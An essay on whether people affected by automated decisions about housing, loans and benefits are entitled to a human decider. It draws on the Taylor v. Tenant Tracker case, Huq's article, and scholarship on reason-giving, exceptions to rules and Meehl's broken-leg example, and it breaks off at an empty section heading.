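# Reason-giving, exceptions and the case for human involvement in automated decisions

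## What people ask for when they ask for a human decision

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with no human judgment between the input and the result. Public agencies, lenders and employers use software in this way, or close to it, to sort applicants for benefits, loans and jobs. Some rejected applicants object to the outcome, while others object that they had nobody to talk to when they wanted to explain themselves, point out a mistake or ask for leeway. A right to a human decision addresses the second complaint. It is a claim that a human must make, or remake on request, a decision that software would otherwise make.

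A housing case from Arkansas has been used to argue for a right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision*, a 2020 law review article by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, presents the case as a refusal by a machine. In that account, Catherine Taylor lost her federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check, and nobody noticed the error until one person took the trouble to look. The court record differs somewhat from this account and is more useful.

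### The Taylor case

Catherine Taylor and her husband applied in September 2008 to the Benton Public Housing Authority for a Section 8 voucher, which helps low-income households pay rent. In April 2010 they reached the top of the waiting list and met with an employee, Wanda Taylor (no relation), for the criminal background check that federal regulations require. The authority bought its checks from Tenant Tracker, whose report on Catherine Taylor listed five criminal entries that belonged to other people.

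Judge Colloton (2013) describes what happened next in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc*, a federal appeals court opinion. Two entries concerned a "Chantel Taylor" with the same birth date, whom a Florida court had convicted of aggravated child abuse; the search had picked her up as a possible alias. The other three concerned an Illinois woman with Taylor's name and birth date who had convictions for theft, forgery and drug possession. The official doubted the Chantel entries as soon as she saw the first name, and crossed them out. The Illinois entries mentioned a tattoo reading "Troy" on the left ankle. The official looked at Taylor's ankle, saw no tattoo, and noted this on the report. A supervisor compared height, weight, eye colour and hair colour and agreed. This took five to ten minutes, and the authority approved the application the same day. A second search, run with the extra identifying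 details, came back clean about 28 hours after the first.

So the housing authority never refused Taylor because of the check. She lost the voucher because she had found a job in the meantime and her family no longer met the income qualifications, as Judge Miller (2011) records in the earlier trial court order, *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc*.

Other organisations did refuse her over a wrong record. Consumer Reports' *Congress must address activities of the “fourth bureau”* (2011), a letter to two US senators drawing on Washington Post reporting, describes how a local Red Cross denied Taylor a job after a company named ChoicePoint attributed another woman's methamphetamine charge to her. The Markup (2020) reviewed hundreds of federal lawsuits against tenant screening companies and found dozens of people who alleged that they had lost housing because of a company's mistake. These are allegations,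 and lawsuits are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen, but Taylor's is clearly not an isolated case.

A person at the Red Cross presumably read the ChoicePoint report too. Besides her own judgment, the housing official also had Taylor in the room, the report in front of her and a few minutes to compare the two. Some of what might be credited to human judgment was due to those circumstances.

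### Corrections and exceptions

Taylor both offered and received reasons at her meeting, and people tend to treat the two as one. Offering reasons means presenting facts or arguments to the person or system that decides. Taylor told the official that her common name had caused this confusion before, and her bare ankle was better evidence than anything she could say. Receiving reasons means learning why a decision is coming out as it is. The official went through the report in front of her, so Taylor knew which crimes she had to deny.

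People can get an explanation without a chance to respond, or a chance to respond without an explanation. A refusal letter may explain the decision fully but give no address for a reply, and an application form may have a large box for comments but lead only to a yes or no. But a person who doesn't know what went wrong can seldom offer the reason that would put it right. Consumer Reports made this point about data files in general, noting that people can't ask to correct a file they don't know exists.

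What Taylor offered was a factual correction, a reason showing that someone had applied the rule to wrong or missing facts. She had no quarrel with the screening rules themselves. If the authority had acted on the report as printed, the result would have been a wrongful denial, a refusal of something she was entitled to at that moment. (The opposite error is a wrongful grant, an award of something the person was not entitled to. An official who waved every applicant through would make plenty of those.)

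Suppose a different applicant's household has an income limit of $30,000 a year, and she earned $30,001 because she stayed late one evening to cover for a sick colleague. The agency has the right person, year and figure, and she doesn't dispute them. She says that the limit exists to direct help to households that can't manage their rent, that hers can't, and that the extra dollar doesn't change this. She is asking for an exception, which is a departure from a rule that does apply, because applying it here would defeat its purpose or be unjust.

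Better data would have prevented Taylor's ordeal, but it would not help the applicant who was one dollar over the limit, because more accurate records would only make her refusal more secure. A better explanation wouldn't help her much either. The agency could send her a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. It would tell her that with one dollar less, she would have qualified. This explanation would be short and also faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. She would know exactly why she was refused and still think the decision was wrong.

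Although it is easy to sympathise with her, her case is hard to generalise from. The next applicant is at $30,002 and has a story too, and wherever the limit is set, someone will be just over it. Vouchers are also scarce, as Taylor's own wait of about nineteen months shows, so an exception for one household may mean a longer wait for another.

Her plea also differs from a plea for mercy, although the two can sound alike. Huq describes mercy as official discretion to soften a consequence the law otherwise allows, and notes that nobody is generally thought to be entitled to it. The one-dollar applicant makes a stronger claim, that the rule's own purpose supports her case.

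Both women rely on individual context, meaning facts about one person's situation that the rule or model does not ask for. The missing tattoo helped correct the record, whereas the sick colleague is offered as a reason for an exception. The complaint "the system ignored my circumstances" is ambiguous partly because people may use it to report an error or to request an exception, which call for very different remedies. People who make the complaint often appeal to individual justice, the idea that an official should judge each case on its own merits and not by generalising from others.

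Taylor's actual situation ended up closer to the one-dollar applicant's than the usual account suggests. Once she had a job, the income limit applied to her correctly. If she had asked to keep the voucher anyway, she would have needed an exception.

### Rules and standards

Whether somebody needs an exception depends on how the law is written. A rule, such as an income limit, fixes the relevant facts in advance, while a standard, such as "reasonable", leaves them for somebody to decide after the events. If the housing law offered vouchers to households that "cannot reasonably afford" their rent, the one-dollar applicant would not need an exception, because the official would have to weigh her rent, her wages and the late shift as ordinary evidence.

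Two officials applying the same standard can weigh the same evidence differently. Nobody needed to litigate the meaning of the income limit, but Taylor's lawsuit against Tenant Tracker involved a standard. The Fair Credit Reporting Act obliges reporting companies to follow "reasonable procedures" to assure the greatest possible accuracy. An earlier case under the same words had involved a landlord's report with twelve possible eviction suits, only two of which were the applicant's. As Miller recounts, a trial judge thought that report accurate enough, a panel of three appeal judges disagreed by two to one, and the full appeals court then split five to five, which left the trial judge's result in place. Miller followed that result and ruled against Taylor. Colloton held that a tied vote sets no precedent, left open whether Tenant Tracker's procedures were reasonable, and rejected Taylor's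 claim because she had not shown actual damages.

Rules are easier than standards to write into software, because a programmer needs to know which facts matter before anyone applies. But software systems differ a lot in what information they can take in.

### What a system can take in

The simplest kind of automated system consists of hand-written rules. A programmer turns the legal text into conditions, such as "if household income exceeds the limit, refuse." The program uses only the information that the form has fields for. It can contain exceptions, but only those somebody thought of beforehand. A programmer could add a tolerance of fifty dollars so that the applicant who is one dollar over the limit gets her voucher, but the program would still refuse an applicant who is fifty-one dollars over and misses the new cutoff by one dollar.

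Developers build statistical predictors differently, by training a model on past cases to find the pattern that links their features to known outcomes. In Huq's notation, the result is a function *f*(*x*) that produces an output *y* for any input *x*. For a loan, *x* might hold a person's income, debts and missed payments, and *y* might be the chance of default. The lender then picks a threshold *t* and refuses every applicant whose *f*(*x*) is greater than *t*. The function captures the correlation between missed payments and default, but not why a particular borrower missed her payments.

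If hospital stays are not part of *x*, a borrower who missed three payments while she was in hospital gets the same score as anyone else with the same income, debts and missed payments, whatever explanation she might have given. Her complaint could still be a factual correction, since the missing fact may have made the prediction wrong for her. If she accepts that she is a poor risk but says she deserves the loan anyway, she is asking for an exception. Predictors also reduce the one-dollar problem without removing it. An extra dollar of income will usually change a score only slightly, but a threshold still separates people whose scores are nearly identical.

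Language models, the third kind of system, are trained on text and can read a free statement and write an answer to it. An applicant can write to one about her ankle, her stay in hospital or her sick colleague, even if no designer foresaw the subject. Huq's article deals instead with machine-learning tools that predict and sort. The older objection that an applicant has no way of getting her own facts into the machine is strong against a fixed form or a fixed list of variables, but much weaker against a system that accepts a letter.

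A system that accepts a letter does not necessarily deal with it properly. The housing official checked Taylor's claim that the crimes were someone else's. A typed sentence about a tattoo proves nothing by itself. A language model may also treat a well-told story and a true one alike, or apply the limit regardless of what the letter says. Agencies can also combine different kinds of automated system. If a language model extracts the figure $30,001 from the one-dollar applicant's letter and passes only that figure to a hand-written rule, her plea cannot affect the decision.

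### Where a human can enter

Humans shape all of these systems. Huq points out that people choose a model's architecture, select and label its training data, adjust it based on its results and maintain it. People also draft hand-written rules and decide how to handle borderline cases. If a right to a human decision required only some human contribution at some stage, every existing system would satisfy it and the right would have no effect.

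Designers also work too early to answer the complaint. They can foresee types of case, and a careful designer might have required more than a name and birth date before attributing a conviction to anyone. But they finish before Taylor walks in, so she can't tell them anything or hear anything from them.

A human can enter later by signing off each result before it takes effect. The Benton official had roughly this role. If Tenant Tracker's report had recommended refusal, her approval would have been an override, which is an official's departure from what a tool recommends. Sign-off covers everyone, including people who would never think to complain, but it takes staff time on every file, and most files may be routine. The remaining possibility is review on appeal, in which the affected person asks for a decision to be looked at again. This concentrates effort on disputed cases, but it leaves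 out anyone who does not know there is something to dispute or who gives up.

People who ask for a human decision usually want a human to step in after the machine has classified a particular person, as happens in both sign-off and appeal. Huq reads the demand the same way and compares it to the difference between rules and standards. A standard gets its content after the event, and people who demand a human likewise want somebody to exercise judgment once the case exists. Taylor could identify the wrong entries only after the search had produced them, and the one-dollar applicant has nothing to plead until the limit is applied to her. A person could ask for no machine at all, but most complainants would get what they want from a human who reconsiders the result with an open mind.

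Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to.

Huq doubts that the wish to give reasons can support a general right to a human decision, and would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Others think that only a human can hear a reason in the sense that matters. This disagreement raises the questions of whether people's interest in offering reasons and asking for exceptions justifies requiring a human decider, and whether more accurate records, a more flexible rule, or a machine that can take in an appeal and act on it could meet that interest instead.

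## Arguments on whether hearing reasons requires a human

The argument that only a human can hear a reason has four premises:

1. People have an interest in offering reasons that could change a decision about them.
2. This interest is weighty enough to oblige the decider to take their reasons up.
3. An automated process cannot take reasons up.
4. A human can.

If all four are true, an agency wrongs the person it refuses when it leaves the decision to software, and the remedy is for a human to decide.

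Whether software can take up a reason depends on what "take up" means, and an argument that switches between meanings fails. In a thin sense, a decider takes up a reason if the decision changes when the reason is good and stays the same when it is bad. In a thicker sense, the decider must also understand the reason and answer to the person for the result. The thin sense fits people's interest in changing outcomes, but a good enough program could take up reasons in that sense. It is easier to deny that software can take up reasons in the thicker sense, but that argument relies on a different interest, which is having somebody understand them and answer to them whatever the outcome.

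Few people dispute that a person has an interest in changing the outcome when her reason is a factual correction, like Catherine Taylor's. The one-dollar applicant's interest is more doubtful, because lawmakers who set a fixed limit may have meant to make her reason irrelevant.

### Being heard for its own sake

Some legal scholars hold that people have an interest in speaking even when nothing they say will change the result. Huq considers two versions of this view. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, wrote in 1981 that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth". T.R.S. Allan thought that people participate as morally responsible, equal citizens, and that the law's claim on their allegiance depends on their participation.

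Huq looks for this interest in existing law, reasoning that if courts ignore it and nobody seriously objects, it probably doesn't matter much. The clearest place to look is the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which lets criminal defendants choose a lawyer or represent themselves. Most have a lawyer, so he thinks the amendment protects their choice of who acts for them rather than their taking part in person. Those who represent themselves must follow formal procedures they may barely understand. He admits that he may have no complete answer to Allan.

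The example doesn't fully support his conclusion. A defendant whose lawyer does all the talking evidently doesn't need to speak for herself, but the lawyer is still putting her side to a judge who has to listen. The example doesn't establish whether she could do without a listener.

Huq's argument about dignity is stronger. People who appeal to dignity usually assume that a human decision-maker shows more respect than a machine, which he points out is an empirical claim. An official with a long queue of welfare claims may judge a claimant in moments, expose her failings, and dislike her for a bad reason or none, and she avoids this treatment if a machine decides. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. But Woebot's users chose to use it, and it had no power to refuse them anything.

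He also suggests that the wish for a human may be temporary, since today's children may grow up without it, and for now it looks to him like "little more than an aesthetic preference". But a claimant who feels insulted today gains little from the thought that her grandchildren would not. Still, her feeling doesn't by itself entitle her to an expensive remedy.

Mercy is an even weaker basis for requiring a human, because nobody can demand it. Huq adds that officials now show it less often even in criminal cases, where the case for it is strongest. Someone who wanted to revive mercy would have little reason to start with automated decisions.

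Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay on Huq's article. He thinks people may come to demand machine decisions, especially where human ones are perfunctory or take years. His evidence is eBay's automated system for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have needed it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But eBay's customers can shop elsewhere, whereas a family that needs a housing voucher has far less choice.

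### How much the interest weighs

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) bases her case on non-voluntary institutions, whose power people can't avoid or whose goods they can't reasonably go without. She argues that people who live under such institutions have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan their conduct by them, and hold deciders to account for mistakes and unfairness. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs based on a scoring model that nobody could explain to them. Bax asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

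A weighty interest is not yet a right. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a constraint on what deciders may do, and she sets three conditions for it:

- The constraint protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable, in the sense that nobody could reasonably reject it.

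She concludes that institutions owe people explanations in terms of rules. An institution should say which rule it applied, why the rule is appropriate, and what people generally need to do to satisfy it. Evidence of unfairness is not enough. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have that legal help, and unless they know why an employer thinks the score matters, they can't tell whether they have anything to contest.

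The right to receive reasons exists partly so that people can offer better ones. Vredenburgh notes that an explanation can't overturn a refusal of benefits unless there is also an appeals process. She also wants institutions to provide free experts. Her model is the caseworker. Before a pilot scheme automated the process, Indiana's welfare claimants could phone a caseworker to find out which form they had forgotten to sign. She thinks some of these experts could be AI systems, and would save human labour for people going through appeals and similar procedures. She sees a stronger case for human experts when a decision imposes a harm.

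So her argument supports the claim that the interest places a duty on deciders, but it doesn't show that they must provide a human. The comparison with alternatives is the hardest of her three conditions for a right to a human decision to meet, because a human decider would have to protect people's self-advocacy better than, say, a clear explanation followed by a machine that reassesses the file with the new facts added.

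Carlo Ludovico Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, doubt that self-advocacy can ground even a general right to explanation. They hold that such an explanation must be reliable, so that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that others can check it independently. They argue that both demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria and can't set them in advance.

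Cordasco and Véliz find a trade-off in human decisions between following developing judgment and giving explanations that others can verify. They find a structural counterpart in AI systems, so the trade-off gives neither an advantage. Suppose a firm hiring its first head of research learns what it is looking for only during the interviews. It could score every candidate against a list published beforehand, which anyone could check, but it might hire the wrong person. Or it could follow its developing judgment and then offer an explanation that nobody can verify. Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe people a full explanation anyway, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

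They hardly conflict when the rule is an income limit, because the accurate explanation takes one line and the applicant can check it against her payslips. The conflict is more serious for a standard such as "the best candidate", where applicants also have the most to say in support of their case.

The philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that what people want from explanations is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead. This would suit people who mainly want the system to be right, but it offers less to the person asking for a hearing, whose case a generally good system has got wrong.

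### Reasons built in beforehand

Defenders of human decisions also appeal to what officials do when they give reasons. Frederick Schauer, another legal scholar on whom Huq draws, described giving reasons as a way to show respect and as "opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". He also saw it as a commitment to generality. An official who tells the applicant at $30,001 that she is over the limit is committed to refusing the next person at that amount. This commitment also makes exceptions harder to grant, since the next applicant can ask for one on the same ground.

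Huq replies that officials routinely act without giving reasons. Police stop people in the street, the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, trial judges reject objections to evidence, and legislatures pass statutes that transform people's lives without adequate justification. He says a duty to explain everything would "choke the modern state". That seems right, but few people want a duty so broad, so he also considers a narrower one that would cover only matters such as criminal justice and welfare.

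He answers that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers built into the system before it classifies anyone. The apparent lack of reasons is "something of an optical illusion". Reasons in code also guard against favouritism, and they may be harder to manipulate afterwards than the reasons behind a court's judgment.

This accounts for only half of what Schauer valued. Building reasons into a system produces generality, but it can't open a conversation. For example, a lender may have an excellent reason to count missed payments against borrowers in general, but a borrower who missed hers while she was in hospital wants a reply about a circumstance the designers never considered.

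Huq would advise the lender to repair the system. If hospital stays matter, the lender should add them to the data, which would benefit every borrower in that position, including those who would never have complained. Reviewing complaints one at a time leaves a deficient system in use and may delay its repair. It also favours people with the money or knowledge to complain, who don't necessarily have the best reasons.

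He also denies that a mistake alone is enough to wrong somebody. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means they tolerate some wrongful convictions. In Catherine Taylor's case, he thinks the important question is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake about her. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would require, at a minimum, that the tool not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards.

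This is hard to fault as a policy for recurring errors. If a screening company matches convictions on name and birth date alone, it will keep attributing crimes to the wrong people until somebody changes the matching rule, however many individual cases officials check. But changing the rule later doesn't help people who need housing now, and complaints are one way for the company to find out that the rule is bad. Huq allows that individual review might help diagnose problems in this way. The comparison with criminal trials is also awkward for him, since courts accept the risk of a wrongful conviction only after the defendant has had a chance to answer the charge.

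### Whether a reason needs a reasoner

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, defends the thick sense of taking up a reason. He is troubled by Nevada's plan to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits from the evidence and hearing transcripts. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed. The state expected the plan to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

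Press reports on the plan raised the concern that a hurried referee might sign a ruling with a mistake in it, and that a court might then be unable to substitute its own judgment for hers. Pasquale would object even if every ruling were correct, because he thinks a legal opinion should reflect somebody's real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case. He says a language model only predicts the next piece of text and, having no felt experience, can only simulate an understanding of what a refusal will do to the claimant.

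He finds legal support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about the Hindmarsh Island bridge. First Nations women had challenged a development on land they held sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues". Assistants could help him find out what the documents contained, but he couldn't rely on their assessment of the arguments' merit. Justice Kiefel held that he also had to appreciate who was making the arguments. She reasoned that a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the arguments.

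The case supports less than Pasquale wants. The judges objected to the minister relying on other people's work, so their reasoning applies to a trusted human adviser as much as to a language model. The duty also came from a statute that assigned the task to the minister personally, and Parliament could have assigned it to somebody else. Pasquale suggests spreading such work among more people when one minister has too much of it. (In a later immigration case, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages.) The judges did not have to consider whether Parliament could assign the task to a machine.

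Pasquale's remaining claim is about understanding. Saying that a model predicts text describes how it works but doesn't show whether its decisions respond to good reasons, just as a description of the referee's neurons wouldn't show whether hers do. If felt experience is what matters, the description is more relevant, but then Pasquale has to explain why a claimant is entitled to a decider who feels something.

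One possible explanation is answerability. Pasquale treats accountability as literally giving an account, a narrative of how and why something happened. On this view, somebody must take responsibility for a refusal and defend it to the person it affects. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, similarly complains that debates about AI judges focus on the quality of their output and neglect answerability and reciprocity, though he doesn't conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge.

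In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines became better at the job. They appeal to equality between judge and judged, arguing that in a democracy the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions. A language model can't meet this condition as a benefits referee can, because she could lose her job and need benefits herself.

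These ideas give people a reason unrelated to accuracy to want a human involved. But the human who answers for a decision may not have listened to the claimant. A Nevada referee who signs a draft ruling after five minutes is a citizen who could one day be a claimant, and her name is on the ruling. She meets the demand for role reversal and, at least formally, the demand for answerability, even though she may have taken in almost nothing the claimant said.

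To prevent this, Pasquale wants courts to insist on active consideration. He acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce, and quotes the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" and doubted that anyone could define rubber-stamping precisely or verify it cheaply. Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as those on online fishing licence applications, as long as people can appeal to a person reasonably close in time and place.

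### A judge who doesn't know what to do

The remaining premise, that a human can do what the machine cannot, usually gets the least attention. *Hardwiring Hercules?*, by Fordham law professor Courtney Cox (2026), examines the part about receiving reasons. People who demand an explanation for a decision generally want what she calls alignment, which means that the reasons that justify the decision are also the reasons that produced it. Critics say that complex machine-learning systems can't offer this, but Cox argues that conscientious judges often can't either.

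In her imaginary case, *Primo v. Turner*, a driverless car is speeding out of control towards a crowded intersection. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, hacks it to make it swerve, knowing that it will hit a cyclist named Primo. Primo sues. The judge is torn between two theories of how he ought to rule. On one, people who use someone's body merely as a means of saving others must pay for the damage. On the other, public necessity is a complete defence. He gives each theory a probability of one half, and on either theory, ruling the wrong way would be an obvious and serious mistake. Since the options look exactly balanced to him, he may rationally toss a coin. If the coin favours Turner, the judge must then decide whether to mention the toss.

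| Ruling | If Primo should win (probability 0.5) | If Turner should win (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo, because necessity doesn't excuse using him as a means | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner, because necessity is a complete defence | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, because necessity is a complete defence and a coin toss settled it | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

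Under both theories the case has a clear answer, so an opinion that mentions the coin is certain to be wrong, while each of the ordinary rulings has a one in two chance of being right. A rational judge therefore leaves the coin out and writes that necessity is a complete defence. That reason is respectable, but it didn't decide the case. Cox argues that the same thing happens with uneven odds and with more sophisticated ways of handling uncertainty.

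An official applying an income limit is seldom in this position. Cox answers that explanations seem most important in hard cases, and that an opinion in an easy case doesn't reveal which theory the judge would follow when the theories diverge. But her argument is about receiving reasons. The judge could have read everything Primo submitted before tossing the coin, and Primo's arguments may have brought him to even odds. Someone who thinks people need a human to hear them can accept all of this and conclude only that human explanations are overrated.

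In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh avoids the problem of hidden reasons by assessing only written opinions. He proposes accepting an AI judge if its opinions are as persuasive as those of the ordinary human judge it would replace, rather than those of the best judges. According to Cox, Volokh calls this standard the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". Assessing only the opinion makes some sense if nobody can see what moved a human judge, but a skilled writer can often make a persuasive case for either side. A persuasive opinion against the one-dollar applicant wouldn't show that her plea had any chance of succeeding. Testing that would require changing the facts in her letter and seeing whether the decision changed.

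Cox next considers the argument, which she associates with Huq and Coglianese, that people have a right to a better decision, whether from a human or a machine. She objects that this assumes somebody knows what "better" means. Designers who aren't sure may pick an objective and build it in, and she argues that this ignores what is at stake if they picked wrongly.

The one-dollar applicant can illustrate the point, with invented numbers. Say that the designers are 60 per cent confident that the agency should apply the limit strictly, and 40 per cent confident that refusing somebody over one dollar is a grave injustice. If strictness is right, granting her the voucher is a small wrong, of size 1. If it isn't, refusing her is a large wrong, of size 10. The expected wrong of refusing her is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and that of granting her the voucher is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A system with the likelier view built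 in would refuse her anyway. (Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare wrongs across moral theories like this.)

A machine could do this sum as well as a person could, and Cox notes that engineers are already working on systems that stay uncertain about their objectives. Her objection therefore applies only to machines whose objectives are fixed in advance. She thinks the two sides differ over how many cases a single choice should govern, and she says she has no general answer to that question. A driverless car must react too quickly for deliberation, so somebody must choose its rule beforehand for many cases at once. The point of a court may be to confront hard cases, which favours choosing case by case.

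### What changes when software reads letters

Language models change several of the premises that Huq relied on in 2020, and some of the changes help his argument. He had to concede that a tool might lack a feature that mattered to a few people, but those people can now supply it in a letter. This makes it harder to deny that an automated process can take up a reason, at least in the thin sense.

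Huq also made an exception for decisions with an ethical or other normative element, which he thought machines could not make effectively then or in the foreseeable future. Cox observes that such arguments rested partly on technical limits, and that language models can now imitate moral reasoning. Without that exception, Huq's case for machine decisions would also cover pleas like the one-dollar applicant's, which he had reason to keep for humans.

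Other changes weaken his argument. His claim that designers have already put the reasons in fits fairly well with a system that predicts defaults, where somebody chose to include missed payments, but less well with a language model, because probably nobody at an AI company decided how much a sick colleague should count towards a housing voucher. A language model's answer may also change with the wording of the letter, and then the agency loses the generality he valued in coded reasons.

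His right to a well-calibrated decision also becomes harder to apply, because no later event shows whether somebody deserved an exception. A default predictor, by contrast, is well calibrated in the usual statistical sense if about 20 per cent of the borrowers it rates at a 20 per cent risk go on to default.

Three questions need evidence rather than more argument: how often language models change a decision for a good reason and keep it when given a bad one, whether busy officials do any better, and whether claimants feel more respected by a person. If the answers favoured humans, Huq and Coglianese would have to qualify their position, since it depends on machines being at least as good.

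Such findings do less to weaken Pasquale's position. Even if a language model passed every test of accuracy, he would still object that nobody had thought about the claimant. But anyone who agrees with him has to decide how much longer claimants should wait so that a person can consider their cases. These claimants are out of work, and at the speeds Nevada hoped for, the state could issue thirty-six rulings in the time that one used to take.

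## Arguments on whether automated systems can make exceptions

Nevada's referees apply rules that legislators wrote for unemployment claims in general, and a general rule gets some cases wrong however quickly or carefully somebody applies it. Aristotle gave the classic explanation in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* from the fourth century BC. Laws use general terms, but nobody can speak correctly about some matters in general terms, so a legislator writes what holds for most cases, knowing that it won't hold for all of them. Aristotle attributed this to the variety of human affairs and blamed neither the law nor the legislator. He thought that in an exceptional case somebody should correct the law as the legislator would have done "if he were present". He called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead rulers that masons on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each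 stone.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes the problem as a poor fit between a rule and its justification. A legislature might set the minimum driving age at sixteen because only responsible people should drive. The limit is over-inclusive because it bars responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign likewise excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear or a pig. Even if a rule seems to fit perfectly, a case may later arise that nobody could have imagined when the rule was written.

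Officials can respond in several ways when a rule fits a case badly. One who treats the income limit as a rule of thumb will give the one-dollar applicant her voucher, because refusing her would not serve the limit's purpose. One who treats the limit as entrenched will refuse her anyway, which Schauer considers rule-following in the strict sense. Between them is an official who looks for the best decision in each case but gives weight to the value of having a fixed limit. Schauer sees these as points on a continuum. In his view, the most familiar legal systems give rules presumptive force, which strong enough reasons can defeat.

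He also separates a rule's own justification from everything else that might matter. The applicant appeals to the purpose of the limit when she says she can't manage her rent, but to fairness more broadly when she tells the story about the sick colleague. An official who may consider only the limit's purpose would have to ignore that story.

Schauer notes that officials seem to claim less power when they narrow a rule, for instance by admitting the guide dog, than when they extend it to keep out pigs. In the one-dollar case, the applicant's same request can be described either as asking the agency to narrow a rule that refuses households over $30,000 or as asking it to extend a rule that helps households up to $30,000.

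### Four ways to shut out an exception

A good case for an exception can fail in four ways:

- The system has no place to enter the fact that supports it.
- The system accepts the fact but gives it no weight.
- The system has no authority to depart from the rule.
- The system offers no route to anyone who has that authority.

The table applies all four to the one-dollar applicant for each kind of system, and for a human clerk as a comparison. An income limit involves no prediction, so the row for the statistical predictor changes the story slightly. In that row, the agency has replaced the limit with a model that estimates each household's chance of falling behind on rent, and the agency helps households whose chance is above a threshold.

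| Decider | Place to enter the fact | Weight | Authority | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | None, unless the form has a field for it | None, unless a programmer wrote a condition that uses the field | Only for exceptions written in beforehand | Only if the program can send files to an official |
| Statistical predictor | Only the model's variables | Whatever the training data produced, perhaps almost none | None, since staff set the threshold | Possible, for example for scores near the threshold |
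| Language model | Her letter | Uncertain, and may vary with her wording | Whatever the agency allows | Possible, if the model can refer letters to an official |
| Human clerk | A conversation | Depends on the clerk | None, unless the regulations grant it | A supervisor, if one can waive the limit |

A comments box on the form would let the applicant explain her circumstances, but a hand-written rule would still not use the explanation. Her single late shift is relevant to predicting her prospects, because it suggests that her usual income is a little lower than this year's figure. But a predictor that receives only the annual total can't distinguish one evening's overtime from a permanent raise.

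A language model could read about the shift and might respond sensibly, though whether it would is a question for the experiments on such models. But if its instructions require it to apply the limit strictly, the decision will be the same however well it understands her letter.

The clerk can be in the same position. Schauer imagines a police officer with the power to ticket everyone who drives faster than fifty-five miles per hour. She may determine how fast a car was going, but not when to excuse a speeder. A right to a human decision would do little for the one-dollar applicant if the human had only this officer's powers. If the officer were instead told simply to "ensure safe driving", she could excuse whomever she liked within reason. Her power to make exceptions depends on her instructions, and an agency could in principle give either kind of instruction to a software system.

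### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a decisive fact that a model leaves out. In the 1950s he imagined a sociologist predicting whether a professor would go to the cinema that night. An equation based on the professor's age, academic field and introversion gives a probability of 0.9. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would keep the estimate of 0.9. The equation has no term for broken legs because none of the several hundred people in the sociologist's data had one.

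Meehl also explained how the sociologist can use the fact without any data on it. A broken leg is one of many injuries that keep people from moving around, and going to the cinema is one of many activities that require moving around. Everybody knows a good deal about these wider classes, and the sociologist uses that knowledge to reason about a combination that nobody has recorded.

The borrower who missed three payments while she was in hospital is a broken-leg case in this sense, but the one-dollar applicant is not, because the agency already has every fact that the limit requires. The broken-leg example therefore supports letting people add facts to a prediction, but is less relevant to whether anyone should bend a rule.

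Meehl's broken-leg example also justifies fewer overrides than its fame might suggest. Meehl expected mechanical prediction to outperform clinicians' judgment in general, and officials who may override a score for exceptional facts, such as a broken leg, can easily start to see exceptions everywhere. Field records of overrides can be used to check how often officials are right.

In 2022 the example still showed a fairly clear difference between people and machines. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) observes that a judge can consider a new fact about a defendant, such as that he volunteers or has dependents, whereas most data-driven rules have fixed inputs and can't use a feature that was missing from their training data. The difference is less clear for a language model, because its training text contains plenty about injuries and about going out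 in the evening, even if it contains nothing about an injured professor going to the cinema.

### When the law fixes the facts

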